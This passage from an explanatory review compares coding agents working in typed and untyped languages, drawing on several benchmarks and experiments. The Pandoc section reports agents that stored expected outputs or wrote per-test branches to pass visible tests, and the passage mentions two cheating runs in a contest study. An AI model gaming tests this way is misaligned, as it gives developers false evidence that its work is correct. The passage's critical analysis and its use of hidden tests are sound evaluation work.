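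On MBPP, models repaired about 63% of the wrong answers. These rates do not show how much the messages helped, since wrong answers probably occur on harder problems. A model may also succeed on a later attempt by chance. Arimbur therefore compared repair with five independent attempts at each problem for four of the models. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, solved more problems with independent attempts (79.9% against 76.8%), while Llama 3.3 70B solved more with repair (93.3% against 90.9%). The two methods used different temperatures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weak model may gain little from an error message that a stronger one can use.

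### Type errors in less familiar languages

In OCaml, differences between models were much larger than differences between kinds of error. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, gave nine models 50 student programs with type errors and 50 with logical errors. The prompts for type errors included the compiler's message, while those for logical errors included the description of the task but no test results. These are some of the shares of repairs that earned the top mark, which required a correct repair without unnecessary changes:

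| Model | Type errors | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 37.6% | 33.6% |

Eight of the nine models did better on type errors, but never by more than nine points. Given the same type error messages, the best model scored more than 40 points higher than the worst. The two sets contained different programs, so the small advantage for type errors may not come from the compiler's message. Still, strong models could usually repair these real student mistakes in a language with relatively little public code.

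When models write ArkTS or Cangjie, two languages for Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system, they can wrongly use features of more familiar languages. ArkTS looks like TypeScript but forbids some of its dynamic features. According to *ArkEval* (2026), a model may add a property to an object in the usual TypeScript way, but the ArkTS compiler rejects this because the object's class must list its properties in advance. In *CangjieBench* (2026), more than four fifths of the failed Cangjie programs contained syntax from other languages that the compiler does not accept. Most of these programs failed before any test could run, so the compiler's message was the only feedback available.

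A compiler message may identify an error without explaining the rule the model broke. For this reason, an agent in *CangjieBench* can read the documentation as well as run the compiler. Lang and colleagues translated compiler messages for Haskell, OCaml and Scala into instructions. For example, if a model tries to change an immutable value in OCaml, the instruction is to create a new one. For Idris, whose dependent types make it even harder to write code that compiles, *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that compiler feedback mattered more than feedback from running the program.

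### When a type message adds something to a failing test

A type error message needs to do more than report a conflict to be useful. In Shplait, the longest message was the best on average, while a message giving only the two conflicting types was sometimes less useful than the tests. Krishnamurthi and Flatt added detail about a single error, but giving a model more errors at once may not help. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues point out that compiling a finished Rust program can return a large batch of errors, which may be hard for a model to understand.

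Stronger models can make better use of type messages but may need them less. The longest type message raised Qwen's success rate by 19 points over tests alone and Haiku's by only 3, because Haiku could usually find the mistake from the tests. With the names in the code obscured, Haiku's gain rose to 7 points. Type messages may therefore still help strong models with code whose purpose is hard to recognise. However, Krishnamurthi and Flatt did not test the strongest models or programs longer than 113 lines. The contest programs showed that a model gains little from fixing a type error if it cannot solve the underlying problem.

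The Shplait experiment also didn't test type errors in branches that no test runs, where type messages have the clearest advantage. Every planted error made at least five tests fail, so the agent always had some sign of the mistake. When no test runs the faulty branch, even a very strong model gets useful feedback only from the type checker.

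## Agents building new programs in typed and untyped languages

An agent can fix type errors as it goes, so the choice of language may affect the cost of building a new program more than whether the program works.

Alderson, in *Which programming languages are most token efficient*, counted the tokens in short programs that people had written for the same tasks in 19 languages. C took 2.6 times as many tokens as Clojure, and dynamic languages generally took fewer than static ones, which fits the common argument that typed code costs more because it is longer. But programs in Haskell and F#, which are static, were almost as short as those in the most compact dynamic languages. Alderson attributes this to type inference. On a smaller set of tasks, the shortest programs were in J, which works on whole arrays at once and averaged 70 tokens per program against Clojure's 109. These counts cover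 only the finished program, but the cost of using an agent also includes the tokens in its reasoning, its failed drafts and the error messages it reads.

### A small Git in fifteen setups

In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (March 2026), Endoh measured the whole cost of building a program with an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.6 and built a simplified version of Git, the program most developers use to record the history of their files. In phase 1, the agent started from an empty folder and wrote the commands that create a repository, add files, commit changes and list past commits. In phase 2, it added four more commands, such as one that shows what has changed. Endoh prompted the agent to read a specification, implement it and make sure a test script passed.

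Endoh used 13 languages, plus two setups with a separate type checker: Python with mypy in strict mode, and Ruby with Steep. The agent did both phases 20 times in each setup, for a total of 600 runs. The specification used a simple custom hash function instead of SHA-256 to keep libraries out of the comparison. Endoh is one of Ruby's developers and asks readers to keep that bias in mind. Anthropic gave him six months of free Claude use.

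| Setup | Typing | Cost | Total time (s) | Phase 1 (s) | Phase 2 (s) | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | Dynamic | $0.36 | 73 | 33 | 40 | 219 |
| Python | Dynamic | $0.38 | 75 | 33 | 42 | 235 |
| JavaScript | Dynamic | $0.39 | 81 | 36 | 45 | 248 |
| Go | Static | $0.50 | 102 | 48 | 54 | 324 |
| Java | Static | $0.50 | 115 | 64 | 51 | 303 |
| Rust | Static | $0.54 | 114 | 54 | 60 | 303 |
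| Perl | Dynamic | $0.55 | 130 | 84 | 46 | 315 |
| Python with mypy | Gradual | $0.57 | 125 | 53 | 73 | 326 |
| OCaml | Static | $0.58 | 128 | 81 | 47 | 216 |
| Lua | Dynamic | $0.58 | 144 | 96 | 47 | 398 |
| Scheme | Dynamic | $0.60 | 131 | 67 | 64 | 310 |
| TypeScript | Gradual | $0.62 | 133 | 70 | 63 | 310 |
| C | Static | $0.74 | 156 | 65 | 91 | 517 |
| Haskell | Static | $0.74 | 174 | 74 | 100 | 224 |
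| Ruby with Steep | Gradual | $0.84 | 187 | 105 | 82 | 304 |

Ruby, Python and JavaScript, all dynamic, were faster and cheaper for the agent than the other languages, whether static or dynamic. Perl, Lua and Scheme, which are also dynamic, averaged $0.58 and 135 seconds, about the same as the $0.60 and 132 seconds for the seven languages that Endoh classes as static, including TypeScript. These averages don't support Endoh's conclusion that static typing made the agent 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. Ruby, Python and JavaScript also have far more training data than a language like Scheme, as Endoh points out.

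Elixir also did badly in Endoh's test, although it was the dynamic language in which Claude Opus 4 did best on AutoCodeBench. Endoh tried it twice at readers' request, and the runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, while Ruby cost $0.38 both times. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a language's rank on one-attempt problems may not carry over to agents.

Some of the difference comes from setting up a project. A Ruby or Python program can be a single file, whereas Rust and TypeScript projects also need configuration files. In phase 2, when those files already existed, Java took 22% longer than Python, compared with 95% longer in phase 1. Go's gap shrank from 44% to 29%. Haskell's gap did not shrink, although its programs were among the shortest. Endoh suspects that the model did a lot of reasoning when writing Haskell.

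### What a checker costs within one language

Three pairs in Endoh's table come closer to isolating the effect of types, because both setups in each pair use the same or nearly the same language. These ratios, calculated from his figures, compare each typed setup with its untyped partner over both phases. A turn is one cycle of the agent using a tool and reading the result.

| Pair | Cost | Time | Turns | Lines of code | Seconds per turn, untyped and typed |
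|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, with and without mypy | 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.6× | 1.4× | 5.7, 5.9 |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.8× | 1.3× | 6.1, 5.7 |
| Ruby, with and without Steep | 2.3× | 2.6× | 2.9× | 1.4× | 5.6, 5.0 |

The agent was slower with types because it took more turns, presumably to run the checker, read its messages and correct the code. Each turn took about as long as it did without types. Type annotations also made the programs longer, but by a much smaller percentage than the increase in time.

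Mypy made the agent 1.6 times slower in phase 1 and 1.7 times slower in phase 2, so setup does not explain all of the slowdown. Steep's slowdown fell from 3.2 times to 2.0 times. Both checkers added about 40% more lines, yet Steep slowed the agent far more. Endoh suggests that the model is less familiar with Steep than with mypy. If so, even the comparison of Ruby with and without Steep reflects familiarity as well as types.

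Mypy added 19 cents and 51 seconds to the writing of a program. Endoh thinks such delays matter, because a developer who waits 60 seconds instead of 30 for each reply loses focus. A developer who runs several agents at once, or leaves one working overnight, would hardly notice the delay.

### What the passing tests leave out

The extra spending did not measurably improve correctness, but there was almost no room for improvement because 597 of the 600 runs passed. The agent could see the tests and kept working until they passed. Even a setup with no failures in 40 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 7%, so moderate differences between languages would not have shown up.

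Two of the three failures were in Rust and one was in Haskell. Endoh notes that both languages are static but says this may be chance. Luu, in *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, found a fault in the test scripts that explains the Rust failures. One test ran a program at a path that did not exist, so it failed until an agent working in Go linked that path to its own program. After that, the test passed because it ran the Go program, regardless of which language was being scored. Rust scored lower only because it was scored before the link existed.

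In one of the failed Rust runs, the agent reported that the tests were wrong. Endoh thought this was a hallucination because the other Rust runs had passed, but the test set did contain a broken test, so the agent may well have been right.

Endoh accepts that the dynamic programs may contain type errors in branches that no test runs. He argues that this matters little, because an agent that often made type errors would make logical errors at a similar rate, and a type checker would not help with those. But even if the two kinds of error occur together, removing one of them leaves fewer faults. The type errors would be fairly easy to count, because all the generated code is public. Someone could annotate the 20 plain Python programs, run mypy on them and count how many of the reported errors are real faults.

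### The same contest problems in four languages

Wu and colleagues also let agents see the tests, but they used 100 problems and five models instead of one of each. They drew the problems at random from programming contests and had each model attempt all of them in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. An agent had 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. The build files for Rust and OCaml were already in place, so the agent did not have to set up a project.

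Problems differ enormously in difficulty, and a few hard ones can dominate an average. To compare languages on the same problem, Wu and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model for each language model:

log(*tokens*) = *a* + *b*(language) + *u*(problem) + error

*Tokens* is the number of tokens the model wrote during a run, including its reasoning. The constant *a* represents the typical token count in Python, and *u* raises or lowers it for each problem. The term *b* is the effect of the language, with Python set to zero. It is a "fixed" effect because these four languages are the ones of interest, while *u* is a "random" effect because the 100 problems are a sample from a larger population. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a language multiplies the token count by *e* to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.26, the factor is 1.3, so a problem that takes 500 tokens in Python takes about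 650 in the other language, and one that takes 10,000 takes about 13,000.

Qwen's median run used three times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, but the estimated ratio was only 1.69 after controlling for the problem. Differences between problems accounted for 73% to 97% of the variation in token use, depending on the language model.

The first four columns of figures give the percentage of runs in which the agent's program passed all the tests at some point. The last three give token use relative to Python.

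| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml | Java cost | Rust cost | OCaml cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 82 | 86 | 62 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84 | 79 | 84 | 77 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Accuracy varied little between languages, except that Gemma was much less accurate in OCaml. Four of the five models used the fewest resources in Python. For Gemma, neither Java nor Rust differed significantly from Python in resource use. Gemma's figure for OCaml is probably too low, because 51 of its 100 OCaml runs hit the time or turn limit, which ended the count.

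Program length does not explain OCaml's higher cost. The median finished OCaml program was 272 tokens long, about the same as in Java, and the finished program typically made up 4.5% of what the open models wrote during a run. That share was highest in Java, at 8.4%. A comparison of finished programs, such as Alderson's, therefore covers less than a tenth of an agent's output.

Much of the rest went to errors. When Gemma got stuck in OCaml, 92% of its failed drafts did not compile, and it often wrote a draft byte-for-byte identical to one it had already tried. On one problem it repeated itself this way 14 times, with the same type errors, before it correctly identified the error and fixed it. The program then passed every test, using the same algorithm it had used from the start.

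GPT-5.5 had little of this trouble. In OCaml it spent more steps confused about files and build tools (10%) than fixing bugs (6%).

These factors describe a typical problem, and the totals for a whole batch can differ. Counting every token, including those in failed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 6,099 per solved problem in Python and 4,534 in Rust. GPT-5.5 still used the fewest in Python, at 1,998 tokens against 2,150 in Java and 2,630 in Rust. Sonnet's result probably depends on a few hard problems on which it explored for a long time, so it does not show that Rust generally takes fewer tokens. But it does show that a 16% increase in tokens on the typical problem can disappear in the total.

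### What Java suggests about types and familiarity

OCaml and Rust are both stricter than Python and rarer in training data, so either difference could explain their extra cost. Java helps separate the two explanations because The Stack v2 contains about as much Java as Python, but only 12 gigabytes of Rust and even less OCaml. If rarity were the whole explanation, Java should cost about the same as Python.

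For four of the models it cost 18% to 34% more. With GPT-5.5, OCaml cost no more than Java, so the scarcity of OCaml code seems not to have raised the cost for a strong model. OCaml cost 40% more than Java with Qwen and about 70% more with Gemma. The extra cost for weaker models seems to come mainly from their gaps in knowledge.

The extra tokens GPT-5.5 used in Java do not seem to come from trouble with types. The model used 97% of its Java tokens to implement its solution and less than 1% to fix identified bugs. Its median run contained slightly less hidden reasoning in Java than in Python. More of the output was visible text, and Java programs are longer. The open models' solutions had a median of 276 tokens in Java and 190 in Python. Some of that difference is type declarations, but Java also requires every program to sit inside a class and needs more code to read input. Unlike GPT-5.5,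 GLM-5.2 reasoned more in Java than in Python.

The 18% to 34% range is therefore a rough upper limit on how much types hinder these four models on small problems, not an estimate. Java may also be less familiar to the models than the public data suggests, if their later training favoured Python.

Agents also used Python when working in the other languages. GPT-5.5 ran Python code while solving 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones. On one OCaml problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns exploring in Python before it wrote any OCaml, and its first OCaml program passed all 42 tests. An agent that works this way deals with the typed language's demands mostly at the end, after it has worked out the solution.

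### A decoder written from its specification

Luu objects that contest problems are too small to be relevant to real work, and that agents that can see all the tests write brittle code. Wu and colleagues found outright cheating in only two of their 2,000 runs, but a program can fit the visible tests too closely without copying any answers.

For a larger task, Luu gave agents the official specification of zstd, a widely used compression format, and told them to write a complete decoder. The agents had no internet access and could not see the tests. Each agent was GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at either the medium setting or "ultra", which lets the agent do far more work. The languages included Python, Rust, J and assembly.

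Before looking at the results, Luu wrote down some predictions. Luu was 95% confident that the supposed advantage of dynamic languages would not hold up. Luu also expected static languages to do somewhat better at ultra effort, because a compiler gives the model feedback sooner, but was only 60% confident of this, partly because Codex kept making the same mistake when it called the Rust compiler.

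At medium effort, decoders written in the common dynamic languages were, as a group, cheaper and more correct than those written in the common static ones. At ultra effort the results were mixed. A couple of static languages did best, and the better languages included more static than dynamic ones. Very unusual languages did poorly, including J, whose short programs had looked promising. Across all the languages, decoders written in those more common on GitHub tended to be cheaper and more correct, though the correlation was weak to moderate.

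These results refute a general rule that dynamic languages are better for agents, but they don't establish the opposite. Many of the ultra runs had nearly perfect scores, so the order at the top depends on few tests. Luu also had agents build the setup, and then had to correct more than 100 problems in it, counting a problem once for each language it affected. For instance, the Rust agents had no access to Rust's standard tool for finding suspicious code, and the Haskell agents were told to avoid a common library for handling bytes. Luu expects more problems remain.

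Luu removed one test that only about 10% of agents passed at first, with much higher pass rates in some languages than in others. The official zstd program also failed it, because the specification was ambiguous about the case. Had the test stayed in, some languages would have scored higher merely because their agents happened to choose one reading of an unclear sentence.

### Pandoc and the faults that tests missed

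Luu's other large task was to rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats such as Markdown and LaTeX. The task comes from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from their documentation and observed behaviour. Most of the Pandoc runs at ultra effort lasted more than 12 hours, compared with one to three minutes for Endoh's small version of Git.

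Luu let the agents see some of the tests and held others back for scoring. At first, several agents passed every visible test with code that was useless on anything else. Some had stored the expected outputs, and others had written a separate branch for each kind of test. Once Luu told them that hidden tests existed, their scores fell on the visible tests and rose substantially on the hidden ones. Endoh's experiment and the contest problems had only visible tests, so neither could detect such code in any language.

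After both tasks, Luu had a little more confidence that dynamic languages have no meaningful general advantage for agents.

Even hidden tests missed some faults. A quick check found memory errors in every Pandoc program written in C and in all but one of those written in C++. One C program could read memory outside a LaTeX table if the table broke off early. A similar check of the smaller zstd decoders found no memory errors. Although C and C++ are statically typed, they allow out-of-bounds reads, which Python and safe Rust stop with an error.

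Luu estimates that finding and fixing these faults would make the C and C++ versions cost much more than the Rust version. Two programs with the same test score and price can therefore differ considerably in quality. This may also be true in Endoh's comparison of plain Python with Python and mypy, where nobody has counted the faults left in the cheaper programs.

Luu also tested agents on a board game, Guards of Atlantis 2, whose printed rules often do not mean what they appear to. One card lets a player attack a unit and then repeat the attack "on a different enemy hero". The literal wording implies that the first target must also be a hero, but the designer does not intend that requirement. Agents scored about zero in every language.

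### When agents choose the language themselves

In the original version of *ProgramBench*, agents rebuild 200 programs in any language they choose. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and nearly all were written in Rust, Go, C or C++. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, the agents chose Python in 36% of runs. No model rebuilt a program well enough to pass every test.

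In another experiment, the agents had to avoid the language of the original program, and the share of Python rose to 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse under this rule. All three GPT models improved, each by 4.2%, and the other models stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do not reliably identify which language suits a task and their own abilities.

This experiment did not isolate the effect of typing, because an agent that could not use Rust could still use Go, which is also statically typed. But if static types helped greatly with large new programs, such a large shift towards Python should have lowered scores fairly consistently, and for most models it did not.

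### Whether types pay off as programs grow

Endoh expects static typing to become more useful in larger programs, and one of Luu's readers predicted in advance that static languages would overtake dynamic ones as projects grew. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* reports a related complaint about Endoh's test, that very few useful prototypes are as short as 200 lines.

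The results fit this prediction loosely. Python was usually cheapest on contest problems, Ruby, Python and JavaScript were clearly cheapest for the small Git, and dynamic languages lost their lead in the best zstd runs. But the zstd decoder was the same task at both effort levels, so its size cannot explain why dynamic languages led at only one. An agent that works longer has more chances to use what a compiler reports, but it also has more time to fix mistakes that no compiler would report, and Luu's comparison cannot separate these two effects.

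A better test would combine parts of these experiments. Endoh's pairs differ in little besides their types, but the task was too easy to reveal any benefit. Luu's tasks are hard enough and have hidden tests, but Rust and Ruby differ in much more than their types. Running agents on the Pandoc task in Python, with and without mypy, would show whether the extra 50% in cost comes with a higher score on hidden tests.

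MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, already provides much of what is needed for such an experiment. It has 25 programs for agents to rebuild in any of six languages, with about a third of the tests hidden. Its public leaderboard can't be used to compare typed and untyped languages, because it mainly combines results from Go and Ada, which are both statically typed.

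## Agents fixing existing codebases with and without a type checker

An agent working in an existing codebase has to respect interfaces that it did not write and may never have read, whereas an agent building a new program decides what each function takes and returns. If types help agents anywhere, they should help in existing codebases, so large codebases are a fairer test of types than small programs written from scratch. Endoh also expected types to be more useful at that scale.

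Suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and an agent has to give `discounted` a third argument for the currency. Every existing call then has one argument too few. TypeScript's checker lists these calls ("Expected 3 arguments, but got 2"), including those in files the agent never opened. In plain JavaScript the agent has to search the code for the function's name, and it can miss a file that imports the function under another name. A missed call still runs, because JavaScript sets the missing argument to `undefined`.

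*Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development* (Into, 2026) gives a similar example. Claude adds an argument to a function, updates 47 calls and reports that it is done, but it has missed one. The developer probably won't check all 47, let alone look for another, and finds the missed call only after merging the change. Into works on Pyrefly, the type checker that Meta is building to replace Pyre.

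A type checker doesn't find every call that a change breaks. If a shop's code began to represent one quarter as 0.25 instead of 25, calls that still used 25 would pass the check. In Python, mypy by default also misses a call with a missing argument if the function containing the call has no annotations. How much a checker helps with an existing codebase therefore depends on how much of the code has types.

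### Meta's experiment

In May 2026, at a typing summit held with the PyCon US conference, Conner Nilsen presented an experiment by Pyrefly's developers. They had agents attempt the same kinds of task from two benchmarks, with and without a type checker, and used tests to decide which attempts succeeded. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects such as Django, SymPy and Matplotlib, many of them old codebases with few types. MetaSWEBench consists of tasks from Meta's own code, where internal standards keep type coverage higher.

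| | Meta's internal code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | MetaSWEBench | SWE-bench Verified |
| Type coverage | Generally high | Generally low |
| Type checker | Pyre | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
| Success rate with the checker | Rose from 79.6% to 83.9% | No meaningful change |
| Effort with the checker | 21% fewer steps, 14% less time | No meaningful change |

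The exact percentages are from *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap*, an account of the day for people who could not attend.

Without the checker, 20.4% of the tasks failed, so a gain of 4.3 points removed about a fifth of the failures. Gao and colleagues found that type checkers caught 15% of human bugs. If a checker caught the same share of an agent's failures, and the agent then fixed all of them, Meta's success rate would have risen by about three points. A gain of four points is believable given that estimate, although twenty would have been very surprising.

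The agents without a type checker still worked in typed code and could read the annotations in any file they opened. The experiment therefore measures what the checker's messages add, but not any help the agents got from reading the annotations. Measuring both would take a third setup with the annotations removed. This is easy in Python, except where a library such as Pydantic reads the annotations at runtime.

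Nilsen did not say how many runs the percentages are based on. If the runs were independent, each setup would need about 620 runs for a rise from 79.6% to 83.9% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the two setups task by task would require fewer runs, since some tasks are easy and others too hard whatever tools the agent has.

The result for open-source projects is uncertain for the same reason. With one run per setup on each of the 500 tasks and a success rate of 70% to 80%, the difference between setups would have a margin of error of five or six points, so a gain as large as the one in Meta's code could easily go undetected.

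The benchmarks differed in model, checker and codebase as well as type coverage. Comparing agents with and without the checker is fair within each benchmark, but these differences make it harder to say why only one benchmark showed a gain. Claude Opus may have made better use of the checker's messages than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, or Pyre may have reported more relevant errors. Pyrefly's team list the choice of model and checker among their open questions and suggest repeating the experiment on well-typed open-source projects.

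### How type errors distract an agent

The agents' behaviour on the open-source projects is the best evidence that coverage matters. They tended to resolve type-checker errors in neighbouring code (import problems, missing attributes and mismatched signatures) instead of fixing the issue.

In a partly typed project, a checker reports many errors unrelated to the task, and some are not faults at all. Django, for instance, adds certain attributes to classes at runtime, and a checker that doesn't account for this may report them as missing. If a file had 40 errors before an edit and has 42 afterwards, the agent has to work out which two its edit caused. Code in a well-typed project usually passes the check before the agent changes it, so any errors that appear after an edit almost certainly come from that edit.

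Claude tried to fix every error it was shown, which helped when the errors were relevant and sidetracked it when they weren't. GPT kept working toward its goal and ignored type errors until the team changed how it received them. Unfamiliar error messages may also be a problem. When Ronacher tried models in 2025, they struggled with complicated errors from Python checkers other than mypy, and sometimes needed several attempts or never identified the problem. He found Go much easier for them because its types are simple and the compiler enforces them strictly.

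As one remedy, Into recommends a Pyrefly command that silences every error already in a project, so that an agent sees only the ones it introduces. This removes the distraction but does not raise type coverage, so the checker may still not report a call the agent missed in unannotated code.

A team can also have an agent add the missing types first. Pohle (2026) built a three-phase tool for this. In the first phase, the agent turns on TypeScript, installs type descriptions for libraries, and fixes or suppresses the errors that appear. It then forbids variables that silently default to `any` and adds the annotations this requires. Finally, it turns on strict mode, restructures code where necessary, and runs regression tests. Throughout, the tool checks the types whenever the agent edits a file.

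### When and how to show an agent its type errors

Pyrefly's team found that how an agent receives type errors matters at least as much as the errors themselves. Telling a model that it could run a type checker was not enough to make it run one, so the team wrote a simple agent that ran the checker automatically. In this agent, the model thinks, acts and observes the result. The team wrote their own agent instead of using Claude Code or Codex because they wanted to control every message and keep the quality of a commercial agent from affecting the results.

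Checking after every edit worked best. When the checker ran only once, at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything. Frequent checks also prevented what the team call "search spirals", in which a model keeps rechecking the same things after each edit. Even a message that the checker had found no errors was useful, because it confirmed that the model's approach was working. According to the *Recap*, agents with a checker also stopped reintroducing old bugs while fixing new ones.

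The errors had more effect as a separate message in the conversation than when attached to the output that confirmed an edit, where the models ignored them. Nilsen gave no success rates for these variations, so it is unclear how many of the 4.3 points depend on them.

Checking after every edit can disrupt a large change. Once the agent adds the currency argument to `discounted`, all 47 calls are wrong until it updates them, so the checker reports dozens of errors that the agent was already going to fix. A model can use this report as a to-do list, but it may abandon its plan if it reacts to each error immediately.

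Into describes two ways to connect a checker to a commercial agent such as Claude Code without building a new agent. A *skill* is a text file that explains when and how to run the checker, but agents don't follow it reliably. A *hook* is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as when the agent tries to stop. A hook that runs then can keep the agent from finishing while errors remain. In Meta's experiment, where a similarly late check failed, agents could apparently finish without responding to the errors.

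### Real issues in ten languages

*Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (Nazarova, November 2026) reported much less encouraging results for types. Nazarova runs Evil Martians, a software consultancy with a stake in Ruby. The Rails Foundation, which supports the Ruby on Rails web framework, commissioned the firm to build a benchmark of how well agents work on Rails code (Evil Martians, *Rails Foundation*).

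Nazarova began with public benchmarks in which agents fix real issues in mature open-source projects. The benchmarks covered ten languages: TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Ruby, PHP, Go, Rust, Java, C and C++. At the same level of difficulty, agents solved about 65% of the issues in both typed and dynamic languages. In Python they solved 67%.

Such a comparison could be badly wrong without the adjustment for difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which leaves out Python, and 63% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When they introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench's developers took the gap as a sign that models had room to improve in other languages, but the tasks also differed.

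An invented example shows how the mix of tasks alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose an agent solves 80% of easy issues and 40% of hard ones, whatever the language. If three quarters of the Python issues are easy but only a quarter of the Rust issues are, its scores will be:

Python: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

Rust: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

Comparing issues of similar difficulty removes the gap, but difficulty is hard to judge across languages. Wu and colleagues could give a model the same contest problem in four languages, whereas a bug in a Ruby project has no equivalent in Rust. A researcher has to estimate difficulty from something else, such as how many lines or files the human developers changed. Such a measure can favour typed languages, because type declarations make a fix longer and so make the issue look harder. Using the agents' own success rate would be worse.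 If agents found Rust issues hard because of Rust, the adjustment would hide the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

The small number of tasks also makes these comparisons less precise. SWE-bench Multilingual has 170 tasks in C, C++, Go, Java and Rust and 87 in PHP and Ruby, according to SWE-bench's leaderboard. If a model solves about 65% of the tasks, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, before any adjustment. Running more models on the same tasks helps only partly, because 87 tasks are a small sample of the issues that PHP and Ruby programmers face.

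Solve rates may also miss the main benefit of types in a large codebase. The tests for an issue mostly check the behaviour it describes. If an agent adds an argument to a function and overlooks a call that no test runs, the benchmark still counts the task as solved, so catching the mistake with a type checker wouldn't raise the score. Nilsen made the related objection that most SWE-bench tasks have little to do with types.

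### TypeScript and JavaScript after relabelling

JavaScript and TypeScript should again offer the cleanest comparison, but benchmarks do not always label them separately. SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, gives its 43 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks a single label. Nazarova corrected the labels in three public benchmarks and found that agents did no better in TypeScript than in JavaScript on any of them.

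Larger benchmarks alone do not solve the problem. *SWE-PolyBench* (2025) has 1,017 JavaScript tasks and 729 TypeScript tasks. If the tasks were independent, the difference between a single model's scores in the two languages would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. But the benchmark's 2,110 tasks, which also cover Java and Python, come from only 21 repositories, so a single project with unusually clear issue reports or thorough tests could shift the score for its language. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which has 1,632 issues in seven languages, notes that repositories in different languages also follow different paradigms and coding patterns.

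These results make a large advantage for TypeScript unlikely. But the agents hardly used its type checker, so the results do not show that the checker is useless to them. Nazarova found that they ran `tsc`, the TypeScript compiler, in only one TypeScript run out of ten. An agent that never runs the checker can benefit only from the type annotations it reads.

### How much time agents spend on type errors

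Evil Martians also ran agents 24 times on Rails and Rust tasks and recorded how the agents spent their time. Type errors took up less than 1% of it. In one run, an agent spent 13 minutes on a single browser check, longer than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in twelve Rails runs combined. Type errors therefore took an average of less than 65 seconds per Rails run.

This limits how much time a type checker could save by helping agents fix the type errors they already notice. It is weak evidence about errors they don't notice, such as those in branches that no test runs. Rust is more informative here because an agent cannot run a Rust program until it has dealt with every type error.

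Running `tsc` on the TypeScript projects before and after each fix would show how many new type errors agents leave behind. If there were hardly any, agents would gain little from running the checker. If there were many, the next step would be to check how many are real bugs.

The agents in Meta's experiment may also have saved time on exploration. Pyrefly's team saw less of it when the code was well typed and the checker was running, presumably because an agent that knows what a function returns doesn't have to open other files to find out. Nazarova's measure counts the time spent on type errors, so it would not include time spent exploring.

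A language server could in principle provide the same information without a search. Evil Martians tried this with Claude Code's plugin for language servers, but the agents edited the code without using it. Into advises against connecting Pyrefly to agents through a language server. He thinks the command-line version is more efficient because the language server uses more tokens, fills up the model's context and does not reliably keep its error reports in step with the agent's edits. Neither account shows that a language server would fail to help an agent that used it. As with the type checker in Meta's experiment, the agent may need software that delivers the information automatically.

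### One Rails app in three versions

Nazarova's most direct test used three versions of one Rails application. One was plain Ruby. Another had type signatures in RBS, Ruby's own format, which developers usually keep in separate files. The third used Sorbet, a type checker that reads annotations in the code. Evil Martians told the agents to check the types, and the agents did. Over 104 runs in total, the agents solved 58% of the tasks in plain Ruby and between 57% and 61% with RBS or Sorbet. The type tools took up 20% to 28% of the agents' time.

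How small an effect could 104 runs detect? If two setups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs and the solve rate is about *p* in both, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

An even split of 104 runs gives each version about 35. With *p* at 0.58, the margin is 23 points. The next table also gives the smallest real improvement that an experiment of each size would have an 80% chance of detecting.

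| Comparison | Runs | Margin of error | Detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Ruby against one typed version | 35 and 35 | ±23 points | About 29 points |
| Plain Ruby against both typed versions together | 35 and 69 | ±20 points | About 25 points |
| An experiment large enough to detect 4 points | 2,350 and 2,350 | ±3 points | 4 points |

The better of the two typed versions was three points ahead of plain Ruby, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point loss to a 26-point gain. Few people who favour types for agents would predict a 29-point gain. If types prevented 15% of the failures in plain Ruby, the solve rate would rise by only about six points.

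These calculations treat each run as independent. If the same tasks appeared in all three versions, comparing the versions task by task would be more precise. If half of the variation in results came from differences between tasks, the margin for one typed version would shrink from 23 points to about 16, which is still far too wide to detect a realistic effect. Nazarova published every run and script, so others can do this analysis or add more runs.

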